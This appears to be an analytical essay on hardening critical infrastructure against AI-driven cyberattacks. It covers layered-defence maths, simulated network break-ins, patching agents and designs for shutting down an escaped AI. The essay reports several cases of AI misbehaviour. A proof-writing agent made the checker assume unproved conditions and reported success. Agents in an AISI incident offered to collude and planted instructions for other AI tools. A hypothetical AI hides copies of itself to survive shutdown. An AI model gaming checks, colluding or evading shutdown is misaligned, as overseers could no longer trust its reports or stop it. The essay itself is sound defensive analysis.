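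Some people who are optimistic about defence also expect attackers to benefit first. Francis deSouza, who leads Google's security products, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition a "critical window of risk" in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026). The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. It is more sceptical about how much attackers will gain, arguing that AI makes their operations more efficient but not much more effective.

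Lahav's argument about what the endgame can't prove is convincing, but it doesn't establish how long the transition will last or how dangerous it will be. The length of the transition depends heavily on old equipment. New code could be very secure by 2030 while pumps and substations still run programs from 2010, and attackers will target the older programs. Each new AI model also restarts the race between attackers and defenders, since it may find flaws that the last one missed.

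### How to tell whether defenders are gaining time

Verizon's median and Mandiant's come from different sets of flaws, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Researchers could get better data by tracking the same flaws and recording, for each one, when attackers first had a working exploit and when 90% of water utilities had installed the patch. If the gap shrank from 200 days to 50 over a couple of years, defenders would be gaining. A falling median patching time would be less convincing, because the fastest half of organisations could improve while the slowest stayed where they were.

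Censys' tracker shows that the spread of fixes can be partly measured. It counts how many internet-facing PHP services run a fixed version each day and tracks how quickly different countries and networks are catching up. But it relies on the version each service reports, and it doesn't cover equipment inside a plant. Regulators could ask utilities for the same information. They should also ask how often patches cause outages, since a utility can patch faster by skipping tests.

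Researchers could check more directly whether fixes arrived in time once defenders' head start ends, when an open-weight model matches one that developers had kept restricted. They could run the open-weight model on the software versions that utilities actually use, rather than on the latest ones. If it found few serious flaws, defenders would have used their time well. If it found hundreds that already had patches, the problem would be installation. If the flaws had no patches, defenders would have to look harder or write patches faster.

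How many systems need to be patched in time also depends on the catastrophe. If an attacker must disable 60 of a region's 100 power companies to cause a lasting blackout, then fixing the systems of 50 companies in time would prevent it, because only 50 would remain open to attack. But a misaligned AI trying to hide copies of itself needs only a few unpatched machines. If owners patched 99% of the 22.6 million PHP installations that Palo Alto identified, 226,000 would remain unpatched.

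## What protects a system whose flaws remain

Some computers will still have flaws when an attack comes, because operators patch slowly and zero-days have no patch. But a working exploit may get an intruder past only one of several defences. Staff may notice the intruder before the damage starts, or the machinery may be unable to do much harm whatever commands it receives. AI strains these protections more, because one attacker can now run thousands of agents that each try something different.

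### Many attempts against several layers

In a December 2025 op-ed, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University warned that attackers who adapt and work on a large scale could break defence in depth (summarised in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025). Five months later he analysed the problem mathematically in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) and reached a more hopeful conclusion.

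Older automated attacks repeat the same technique, so a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn asks what happens if every attempt is different. Suppose a target has n defences, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions, and each has a chance p of failing against any one attempt. If the defences fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

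L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In Lohn's example the defences are poor ones that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them all fail together only about once in 4,600 attempts, so an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of success. The same formula gives the chances for more defences and more attempts:

| Defences | 5 attempts | 5,000 attempts | 5 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 66% | Nearly 100% |
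| 20 | Under 0.001% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 27 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.06% |

Each extra defence multiplies an attempt's chance of success by 0.43, so 17 more defences are enough to offset a millionfold increase in attempts. That is still a lot for a small utility, since each defence costs money and may slow the staff down. The utility could instead keep ten defences and improve them until each failed about 11% of the time, which would also keep the chance that any of five million attempts succeeds to about 0.1%.

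The calculation assumes that every route into the system passes through all the defences. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) emphasises that an attacker needs only one path on which all the defences fail. If a utility has ten defences on its main connection but only two on a forgotten supplier login, an attacker who tries the supplier login five times has a 64% chance of getting in. Closing that login would reduce the risk far more than adding an eleventh defence to the main connection.

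### Attackers who learn

An intruder who has found a way past a firewall doesn't usually have to find it again. In Lohn's most demanding model, each defence holds until an attacker gets past it and then stays open to that attacker. But every failed attempt may give the attacker away. If it does, the defenders throw the attacker out and repair whatever was broken.

Let u be the chance that a failed attempt goes unnoticed. If each attempt has a chance p of getting past a defence, an attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding. The chance that at least one of A attackers gets past all n defences unnoticed is then

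L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^A

Lohn imagines 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to beat. Nineteen of those 20 attempts fail, so an attacker who beats all 15 defences fails 285 times. If defenders notice 5% of failures, an attacker's chance of never being noticed is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is 4.4%.

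Doubling the defences to 30 lowers the risk from 4.4% to about 2 in 100 million, while doubling the attackers raises it only to about 9%. Lohn is optimistic because of this difference. But small changes can also hurt the defender badly. If defenders notice 4% of failures instead of 5%, the risk rises to 59%.

The formula also leaves out luck, because it assumes every attacker fails the average number of times. Some attackers will get through much faster than average, and the defenders have to stop even the luckiest of the 100,000. Of all attempts on a defence, 5% get past it, 4.75% fail and alert the defenders, and 90.25% fail unnoticed, so the attacker tries again. An attacker therefore beats a defence before being caught about 51% of the time (5 ÷ 9.75). The chance of beating all 15 is about one in 22,000, so four or five of the 100,000 attackers should get through.

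| Situation | Risk by Lohn's formula | Risk allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 attackers, 15 defences, 5% of failures noticed | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 defences | 2 in 100 million | 0.02% |
| 200,000 attackers | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| 4% of failures noticed | 59% | Nearly 100% |

Lohn's main conclusion holds after this correction, because doubling the defences still cuts the risk enormously. But keeping the risk below 5% takes 22 defences rather than 15.

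He also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That assumption is reasonable for rival criminals but much less so for copies of one AI. Suppose the copies learn a general way past each security product that still works after the defenders change the passwords. They would then need about 285 failures in total rather than 285 each, and would lose about 14 copies out of 100,000.

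Lohn separately considers how speed affects defences that only delay an intruder until someone notices. If attackers and defenders speed up equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, although attackers can attempt more of them. A change in their relative speed matters much more. Suppose defenders typically take as long to notice an intruder as the intruder takes to get past one defence. About 0.005% of intruders then get through ten defences. If only the intruders become twice as fast, 0.7% get through, about 150 times as many.

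### Simulated companies, with and without defenders

In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model had first completed an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended company only that April. Zero Energy had much stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately built a way through it.

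The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to take control of the company's research systems in a separate part of the network. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 100,000 runs would cost about $17 million, which means many governments could afford the number of attackers in Lohn's example.

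However, Zero Energy had no security team. Software automatically watched each computer for attacks, but neither people nor AI responded to its alerts. In Lohn's model, an attacker who can keep learning without being removed will always get through eventually. A misconfigured router also let the models skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' own protections for technical reasons. The result is strong evidence that a persistent AI can get through good defences when nobody responds, but much weaker evidence about networks with an alert security team.

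*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks while another AI agent, given a 30-minute head start, defended them. The attacker won all ten runs on a company network where an intruder could move easily between machines. It won none of the ten on a military-style network that divided a hospital organisation and a government agency into well-separated zones, though in one of these runs it took over a gateway after the defender had stopped working. In another, the defender never detected the attacker's more than 80,000 password guesses, but the barriers between zones held.

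Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. That is plausible, but the company network also had preset passwords on its equipment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the barriers from that of the passwords. Several of the researchers work for a company that makes AI security tools. The attacking model was also older than the ones that beat Zero Energy, which was divided into three parts, so a fairer test of the barriers would use the newest models.

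One defending agent left a password in a readable file while securing the company's computers, and the attacker found it. Others locked themselves out. Mistakes like these could shut down a real business, which may be one reason a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

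Simulations can also underestimate defenders. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes early trials in which Microsoft's security software cut off user accounts and isolated machines so aggressively that an autonomous attacker achieved almost nothing. This was partly because alerts left over from earlier trials had made the software more aggressive, so the researchers began clearing them between trials. The paper also cites less encouraging work on other products, including a study in which most of the eleven commercial tools tested neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks.

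### Noticing the intruder

Organisations differ greatly in how well they notice intruders. CISA tested two that had asked for its help and published the results in August 2026. According to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), the testers got into both with deceptive emails. At the water organisation, three people clicked on a malicious link, and security staff isolated their computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

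The testers then asked the water organisation for the access they would have had if nobody had noticed. They reached its business systems and a machine that controlled access to the operational technology, where the staff caught them again. At the government organisation, the testers reached sensitive systems and nobody responded. The security software had raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms hid them.

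In Lohn's model, the government organisation's chance of stopping an attacker who learns would be close to zero, however many defences it bought. False alarms are a common problem. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. AI could help a great deal by checking every alert, which no human team could do.

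The intrusion at Hugging Face earlier in 2026 suggests that defenders rarely catch an individual action. According to SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, the AI carried out about 17,000 actions, most of which failed, and the company's own AI-assisted monitoring gave the first warning. If each action had carried a 5% chance of getting the AI thrown out, it would almost certainly have been gone within the first hundred. Each of these actions is probably much smaller than an attempt in Lohn's model, but his 5% still looks optimistic for a fast, quiet intruder.

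Most attackers don't yet need to beat a well-layered network. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited new weaknesses. Ordinary layered defenses should therefore still stop many of these attacks.

### One flaw behind every layer

All of these calculations are much less reassuring if one flaw can open several layers. In eight of Balassone and colleagues' ten runs on the company network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the program the defenders used to monitor and manage their computers. Velociraptor could run commands on every machine it protected, so the attackers could too.

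As with Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques, even a small chance of a shared failure can outweigh the benefit of more layers. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker has a flaw that defeats every layer, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × L, where L is the chance of getting through all the layers without it. Against 27 of Lohn's weak defences, an attacker making five million attempts would have about a 1.06% chance of success instead of 0.06%, and no number of extra defences could bring that below 1%. Reducing the risk much further would require making the shared flaw less likely or less powerful.

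Cryptography is probably the most widely shared foundation. Computers use it to keep messages secret, check who is logging in and confirm that a software update comes from its maker. Someone who could defeat those checks might log in as an engineer, send commands as a plant's operator and install a malicious update, without finding a separate flaw in each system. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that critical infrastructure and nearly every other part of modern technology depend on cryptography.

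AI led to two discoveries about cryptography in late 2026, with very different implications. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on some problems involving structured lattices, which are grid-like patterns of points in many dimensions. Several new standards rely on these problems to protect data against future quantum computers. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

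CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far beyond practical reach. The attack matters mainly because it shows that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever be useful against the real standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

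The other discovery affects cryptography that protects the internet today. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies have not published the details. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and received a briefing, advising people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common methods.

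Experts currently believe the newer standards hold, but some of the older foundations are weaker than people thought. These weaknesses had always been there, but a defender who had counted ten independent layers a year earlier could not have known that several might rest on the same weak mathematics.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be 0.01%. The panel also wants operators to be able to replace one scheme with another quickly. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) calls this agility a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. An old pump controller that its maker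 no longer updates may never move to them, so it will need protection that doesn't depend on cryptography.

### Limits that no command can override

*Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*, from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, assumes that a skilled and determined adversary "can and will" penetrate a targeted network. Under its method, an operator identifies the few failures that would be unbearable, works out which devices could cause them and how an attacker might reach those devices, and then changes the engineering so that those failures cannot happen.

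A water utility, for example, might add a chemical to drinking water with a pump that can run at a hundred times the normal rate. An intruder who controls that pump could poison people. If the utility instead installs a pump that physically can't deliver more than twice the normal rate, the intruder can at most double the dose. A mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high could protect the pipes in a similar way.

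These physical limits don't depend on the number of attackers, their skill or the state of cryptography. In the formula for L, more attempts make a break-in more likely, but the pump still can't exceed its maximum rate. Physical limits are therefore one of the few kinds of hardening that could work against an AI much more capable than the defenders, provided that it can't send someone to replace the pump.

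Steffenson, who works at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI strengthens the case for such redesign, because a one-time change to the equipment looks cheaper as constant monitoring and incident response become more expensive. Steffenson also explains that operators resist because connecting everything to a network saves money immediately, while the value of resilience is nearly impossible to measure until a disaster. The aim is to protect the most important functions, so operators can leave the rest connected.

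There is little public evidence of how much the method reduces risk. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* reports the developers' claim of great success in pilot studies with a large electric utility and a national security system, but gives no figures. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, explains the method's purpose for utilities that face cyberattacks as well as rising demand and bad weather. The physical argument is convincing for individual machines. It is harder to apply to a bank, where every payment is a computer command, or to a power grid, where many failures that are tolerable on their own could together cause a blackout.

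### Working by hand and rebuilding

When the computers fail, people may still be able to run the equipment by hand, as Ukraine's power workers did in 2015 and some American water utilities did in July 2026. But this takes enough people who know what to do. Suppose a utility has 40 pumps and valves that someone must visit every four hours, and each visit takes half an hour including travel. That requires five workers at all times, or 15 a day in eight-hour shifts. A utility with six field workers could manage for about a day before they were exhausted. Neighbouring utilities could send help if the attack hit only one town, but they would have no workers to spare if an AI attacked every utility in the region at once. A plan that works well for ordinary attacks could therefore fail in a large attack that could cause a catastrophe.

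An intruder who has spent months inside a network may have altered the backups, so using them to rebuild the computers could let the intruder back in. The original flaw may also still be there. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over the part of Zero Energy it was targeting. A company that took two days to rebuild a similar network and reconnected it without closing the way in could lose it again by the next day. It would do better to keep the most important equipment offline until it had closed the way in.

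Restoring a developer's computers does not stop a thief who already has a dangerous model's weights, or an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere. Almost all the protection against these routes to catastrophe has to come before the weights are copied.

Organisations often discover gaps in their plans only when they practise them. *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) reports that a trade group for infrastructure operators called for such practice after the outages of November 2026. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that a written assessment can't establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. The most useful drill would take a utility's control computers offline without warning for several days, long enough to show whether staff could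 keep operating without them.

### How to test whether the layers hold

AISI could learn much more from Zero Energy by running it again with a good security team on duty, then with AI defenders, and then with both. Comparing these with the original runs would show how much protection the barriers provide and how much the defenders add. The testers should also let many copies of the attacking model share information, since Lohn's assumption that attackers work alone favours the defender.

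Testers could vary the number of layers to check whether the layers fail independently. Suppose an attacker gets past five layers in 40% of runs. If five more layers of similar quality fail independently of the first five, the attacker should get past all ten in about 16% of runs (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If the attacker still succeeds in 35%, the layers probably share a weakness, which the testers can look for.

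The two organisations CISA tested had volunteered, so their results can't show how common either outcome is. If CISA tested 100 randomly chosen utilities and half of them stopped the intruder, the share of all utilities that could do so would probably be between 40% and 60%. Repeating the test each year with the latest AI would show whether defenders were keeping up.

For cryptography, CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent trying, as well as any successes. A standard that survived a month of attack by the best unreleased model would deserve more trust than one that nobody had tested this way. No such test can reproduce an attack by a superintelligence, but it is easier to check whether a physical limit would withstand one, because an engineer can run the pump at full speed and measure how much chemical comes out.

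## Whether defensive work can add danger

A water-treatment pump that physically can't add too much of a chemical is unlikely to make anything worse, but other kinds of hardening might. Defenders who let AI repair their software give it access to programs that society depends on, and tools that find flaws for them would work just as well for an attacker. Good defences could also encourage companies to develop AI faster, or keep a dangerous AI running when people want to switch it off.

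### AI that repairs critical software

An AI that repairs a utility's software needs permission to change the code. If it may also install its own changes, a mistake can reach the pumps before anyone notices. Critics of AI-built defences fear that a misaligned AI could use the same permission to leave itself a way in. Researchers have measured such mistakes in some detail but have much less evidence about sabotage.

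In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 known flaws to repair, each with an input that made the program crash. The three best agents stopped that crash more than 97% of the time. But when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and checked that the program still did its job, only 57–59% of the repairs held up. One agent had prevented a crash by deleting the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. A spending limit five times higher helped little, raising the best agent's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

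People write incomplete patches too. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive-unpacking program that an attacker could trick into writing files outside the intended folder. A 2016 patch checked that each file's location began with the folder's name. If the folder was called "target", the patch stopped a file headed for "secrets" but let through one headed for "target_EVIL". The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

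AI patches seem to add new flaws less often than they leave old ones open. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared AI and human fixes for more than 20,000 software problems. Llama 3.3, an older model, introduced 135 new security flaws, or fewer than one per 150 repairs, while human developers introduced 12. On a smaller set of problems, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two. These are probably undercounts, because the researchers examined only patches that at least two of three automatic scanners had flagged.

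On this evidence, mistakes by AI reduce the benefit of automated repair but don't reverse it, because they rarely give an attacker a new way in. Broken software may be the bigger problem. After the outages of November 2026, the security executive Yuval Itzchakov explained in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches change components that everything else depends on, often without full testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the NSA linked outages to hurried patches for flaws that AI had found.

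AI may do worse when it writes whole programs, which matters because AI is the obvious tool for rewriting old software in memory-safe languages. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six models on 450 programming tasks without mentioning security. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 25.1% of them with code that both worked and resisted the researchers' attacks. This doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because every task came from a place where real software had contained a flaw.

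The models were best at avoiding memory errors, which a memory-safe language would mostly prevent anyway. They were worst at following unstated limits, such as which data a program should keep private. An AI rewrite could therefore remove one kind of flaw and add another. Part of the problem is easy to fix, since one extra sentence asking for secure code raised the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested.

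### Who checks the repairs?

Expert review catches many bad patches that automatic checks miss. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge, tested two AI agents, the general-purpose Claude Code and a simple repair agent from one team's system, on software flaws from the contest. Experts found that 38–46% of the agents' patches that had passed every automatic check were still wrong. For the more accurate contest teams, the share was 16–21%.

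*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for today's backlogs. In the contest, checking one agent's 57 patches took about a week of expert time. As a rough estimate from that rate, one person would need about 35 years to check patches for the 100,000 flaws that the security company VulnCheck counted in 2026, and less than six months for the 1,363 that attackers were known to have exploited. Either seems possible for a whole industry, but patches outside the contest may take longer to check, and the people who know a program well enough to check them are often few and busy.

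AI can help check patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent write patches and another attack them. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new way to exploit the flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack. When the first agent had to close each new hole, its patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of test attacks, compared with 78.1% after a single attempt at repair. Another program ran the attacks and recorded the results, so neither agent could declare its own work a success.

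A model can also catch mistakes by rereading code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 78.7% of their own proven flaws when asked to review their code. A different model might catch some of the rest, but models may miss many of the same flaws. On 44% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' study, at least one of the six models succeeded. If their failures had been independent, the figure would have been above 70%, so many of the tasks must have been hard for all of them.

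Shared weaknesses would matter even more if the AI were trying to cause harm, because a reviewer with similar training might have similar aims. In the July incident at AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The agents' malicious activity also included planting instructions where other AI tools might read and obey them. AISI concluded that some of the attempts narrowly failed, and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

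When defenders use AI for repairs, the AI that writes a patch should have no power to approve or install it. For the most important systems, a person should decide whether to approve and install the patch.

Another safeguard is machine-checked proof, which AI has made much cheaper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote security software along with proofs covering 49,280 conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising them cost a twentieth to a fortieth as much as comparable work by hand, though the estimate relies on a single comparison. When an agent couldn't prove some of the conditions, it told the proof checker to assume they were true and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, it exempted parts of the code from proof instead.

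The agent's code passed every proof despite one serious mistake. The agent had swapped two inputs used to derive a secret key, and nobody had written a condition about their order. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with someone else's software.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of an AI's repairs that passed every test were still wrong. Giving the AI a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%, but letting it write its own brought no improvement. Experts can therefore probably do more good by checking specifications than by rereading code that a proof already covers.

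The tools a proof relies on can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof checker Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. Lean's developers have since written a fix. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on a partly proved compression program. It found no memory flaws in the proved code, but found one in Lean's supporting software and a separate weakness in an unproved part of the program. A hostile AI would look in the same places, so defenders should run important proofs through a second, separately written checker.

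### Tools that attackers can use too

Iranmanesh and colleagues' system finds gaps in patches by writing working exploits. Anyone who removed the part that makes repairs would be left with a tool for writing exploits. Whether such work helps attackers overall depends on how much it adds to what they can already get.

The AI Cyber Challenge offers some indirect evidence. The finalists' systems found 25 zero-days in real open-source projects and patched 12 of them. Their code is now public, but attackers may not gain much from it. Shen and colleagues ran two of the contest systems and two general-purpose agents on the same AI model. The contest systems repaired 42.7% and 29.6% of the flaws, while the general-purpose agents repaired more than 58%. This suggests that most of the ability comes from the model, which attackers may be able to obtain anyway. The test covered only repair, so it is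 weaker evidence about finding flaws.

Training a model for security work is more worrying than building tools around an existing one. A developer that teaches a model to write exploits so that it can test patches also makes the model better at attacking. Public tests could have a similar effect if developers train on them. Shen and colleagues warn that this might happen with PatchBench, which would mostly teach repair, but other public tests measure how well a model writes exploits. There seems to be no good estimate of how much defensive projects have sped up attackers.

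Such a project could do more harm than good if defenders fix flaws too slowly. Suppose it gives attackers a flaw-finding tool six months before they would otherwise have had one. They use the tool to carry out ten serious attacks a month until defenders have fixed most of the flaws it finds, and four a month after that. Without the project, defenders fix none of those flaws, and attackers carry out 180 attacks over two years, all in the last 18 months. With the project, attackers carry out 168 attacks over the same two years if the fixes take a year, but 186 if the fixes take 15 months.

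The project reduces attacks in this example only if the fixes arrive within 14 months. A project that gives attackers something new could therefore help phone users but harm power stations, which patch much more slowly. Restricting access to the tool at first makes such harm less likely. A project that only uses widely available models carries little of this risk.

### Protection as a reason to take more risk

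People sometimes behave less carefully once something protects them, as a driver might speed up after putting on a seatbelt. This is called risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who concluded in 2000 that it happens in some settings but not others. The effect depends on whether people notice the protection, how well they think it works, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and how much control they have.

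AI companies have strong reasons to move faster, and they control their own pace. But their executives may hardly notice whether water utilities have disconnected their pumps from the internet. They are more likely to rely on protections they built themselves, such as heavily guarded data centres. This is guesswork, because research on risk compensation almost entirely concerns injuries and health, and there seem to be no field studies of AI developers.

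Competition may make people reckless whether or not anything protects them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race could gain speed by developing AI unsafely, and they often did so even at the experiment's highest level of personal risk. If people take such risks when the danger to themselves is high, making society safer might not change their behaviour much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that the relevance of such experiments to real AI development depends on their assumptions.

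The earlier model of hardening assumed a 20% chance of a serious attempt at catastrophe and a 50% chance that the attempt would succeed, so the risk was 10%. In the cautious case, hardening lowered the chance of success to 45%. That benefit would disappear if hardening also made companies careless enough to raise the chance of an attempt to about 22%. In the favourable case, the chance of an attempt would have to rise to about 36% to cancel the benefit. The worst combination would be weak hardening that companies advertise as strong.

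*AI Safety* (2024) makes a philosophical argument that safety measures can add danger even if nobody becomes careless. If AI is certain to fail at some point, and more powerful AI fails more disastrously, then a safety measure that delays the first failure makes that failure worse. Similarly, chalk helps a climber grip the rock, but if she is bound to fall eventually, she will fall from higher up.

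The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the assumptions are strong. People could use the delay to solve the underlying problem and prevent the worst failure. The argument would also count against alignment work that only postponed failure. The practical worry is that hardening might prevent the small disasters that would have frightened governments into acting. But a failed attack can also be a warning. A software reviewer stopped the worst attempt in AISI's July incident, and AISI still published a detailed account of it.

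Hardening could also add to the danger from AI by taking money and researchers away from alignment, though there is little public evidence that it has. According to AISI, its Alignment Project had reached £27 million in funding by February 2026, including money from partners. Its grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million. These figures cover only one organisation and can't show how much alignment would have received if nobody had funded hardening.

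Hardening and alignment research are likely to compete for some money, because they share some funders. PatchBench, for example, received money from OpenAI and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports AI safety research. But a utility that replaces its controllers pays for them from its maintenance budget, and the engineers who install them would probably never have worked on alignment. Any loss of alignment funding would offset some of the benefit of hardening, and could outweigh it if the hardening achieved little. Funders can lower that risk by looking for money and people from outside AI safety.

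### Systems that are hard to switch off

A reliable online service often runs in several data centres, so that if one fails another takes over. If the service is a dangerous AI, this design makes it hard to stop. If a government cut the power to a whole region, homes would lose electricity but the data centres might keep running on their own generators.

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper on loss-of-control incidents lists what an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Governments could cut these off, starting with those whose loss would hurt people least. Electricity comes last, since losing it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions. Making the electricity supply more resilient therefore makes this last resort harder to carry out. This is one reason for the manual off switch that Gruetzemacher proposes for large power systems.

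He compares other cut-offs to the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. They would act automatically in accidents that unfold too fast for people to respond, and if a cut-off failed, it would disconnect the AI rather than leave it running. He generally advises against automatic cut-offs for whole power grids, because a false alarm would do so much damage. A cut-off of this kind also gives attackers a new target, because someone who sabotaged it could cause an outage without breaking into anything else.

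Stocks of food and medicine have the opposite effect, because they make a shutdown less deadly. Suppose an escaped AI would kill a billion people if it attacked, and that a shutdown would certainly stop it but would kill 100 million through hunger and lack of medicine. Leaders trying to minimise deaths should order the shutdown once they think an attack is more than 10% likely. If emergency stocks cut deaths from the shutdown to 10 million, that threshold falls to 1%. Acting early matters because an AI that has only just escaped may not yet have set up copies elsewhere.

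A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If leaders always acted at a probability of 1%, about 99 of every 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and each would still kill 10 million people. Better ways to confirm that an AI is out of control would therefore matter as much as the food.

Emergency stocks would also let a shutdown last longer. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the networks come back. Governments would have to find those pieces before restoring service, and a country with six months of food could search much longer than one with two weeks of food. An AI planning a takeover would have to allow for this, which makes its plan less likely to work. Gruetzemacher argues for these effects but does not measure them, and no government has tried such a shutdown.

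Whether resilience makes leaders more or less willing to switch off AI therefore depends on what it keeps running. If a hospital has paper records and fuel for its ventilators, it can keep treating patients while the networks are down, so leaders have less reason to hesitate. They would have more reason to hesitate if the hospital had three backup systems that all depended on the same AI. This is mostly a reason to design resilience differently, though resilience could do more harm than good if essential services came to rely on an AI that nobody dared to switch off. A hospital could test how much it relies on its AI by turning it off for a day.
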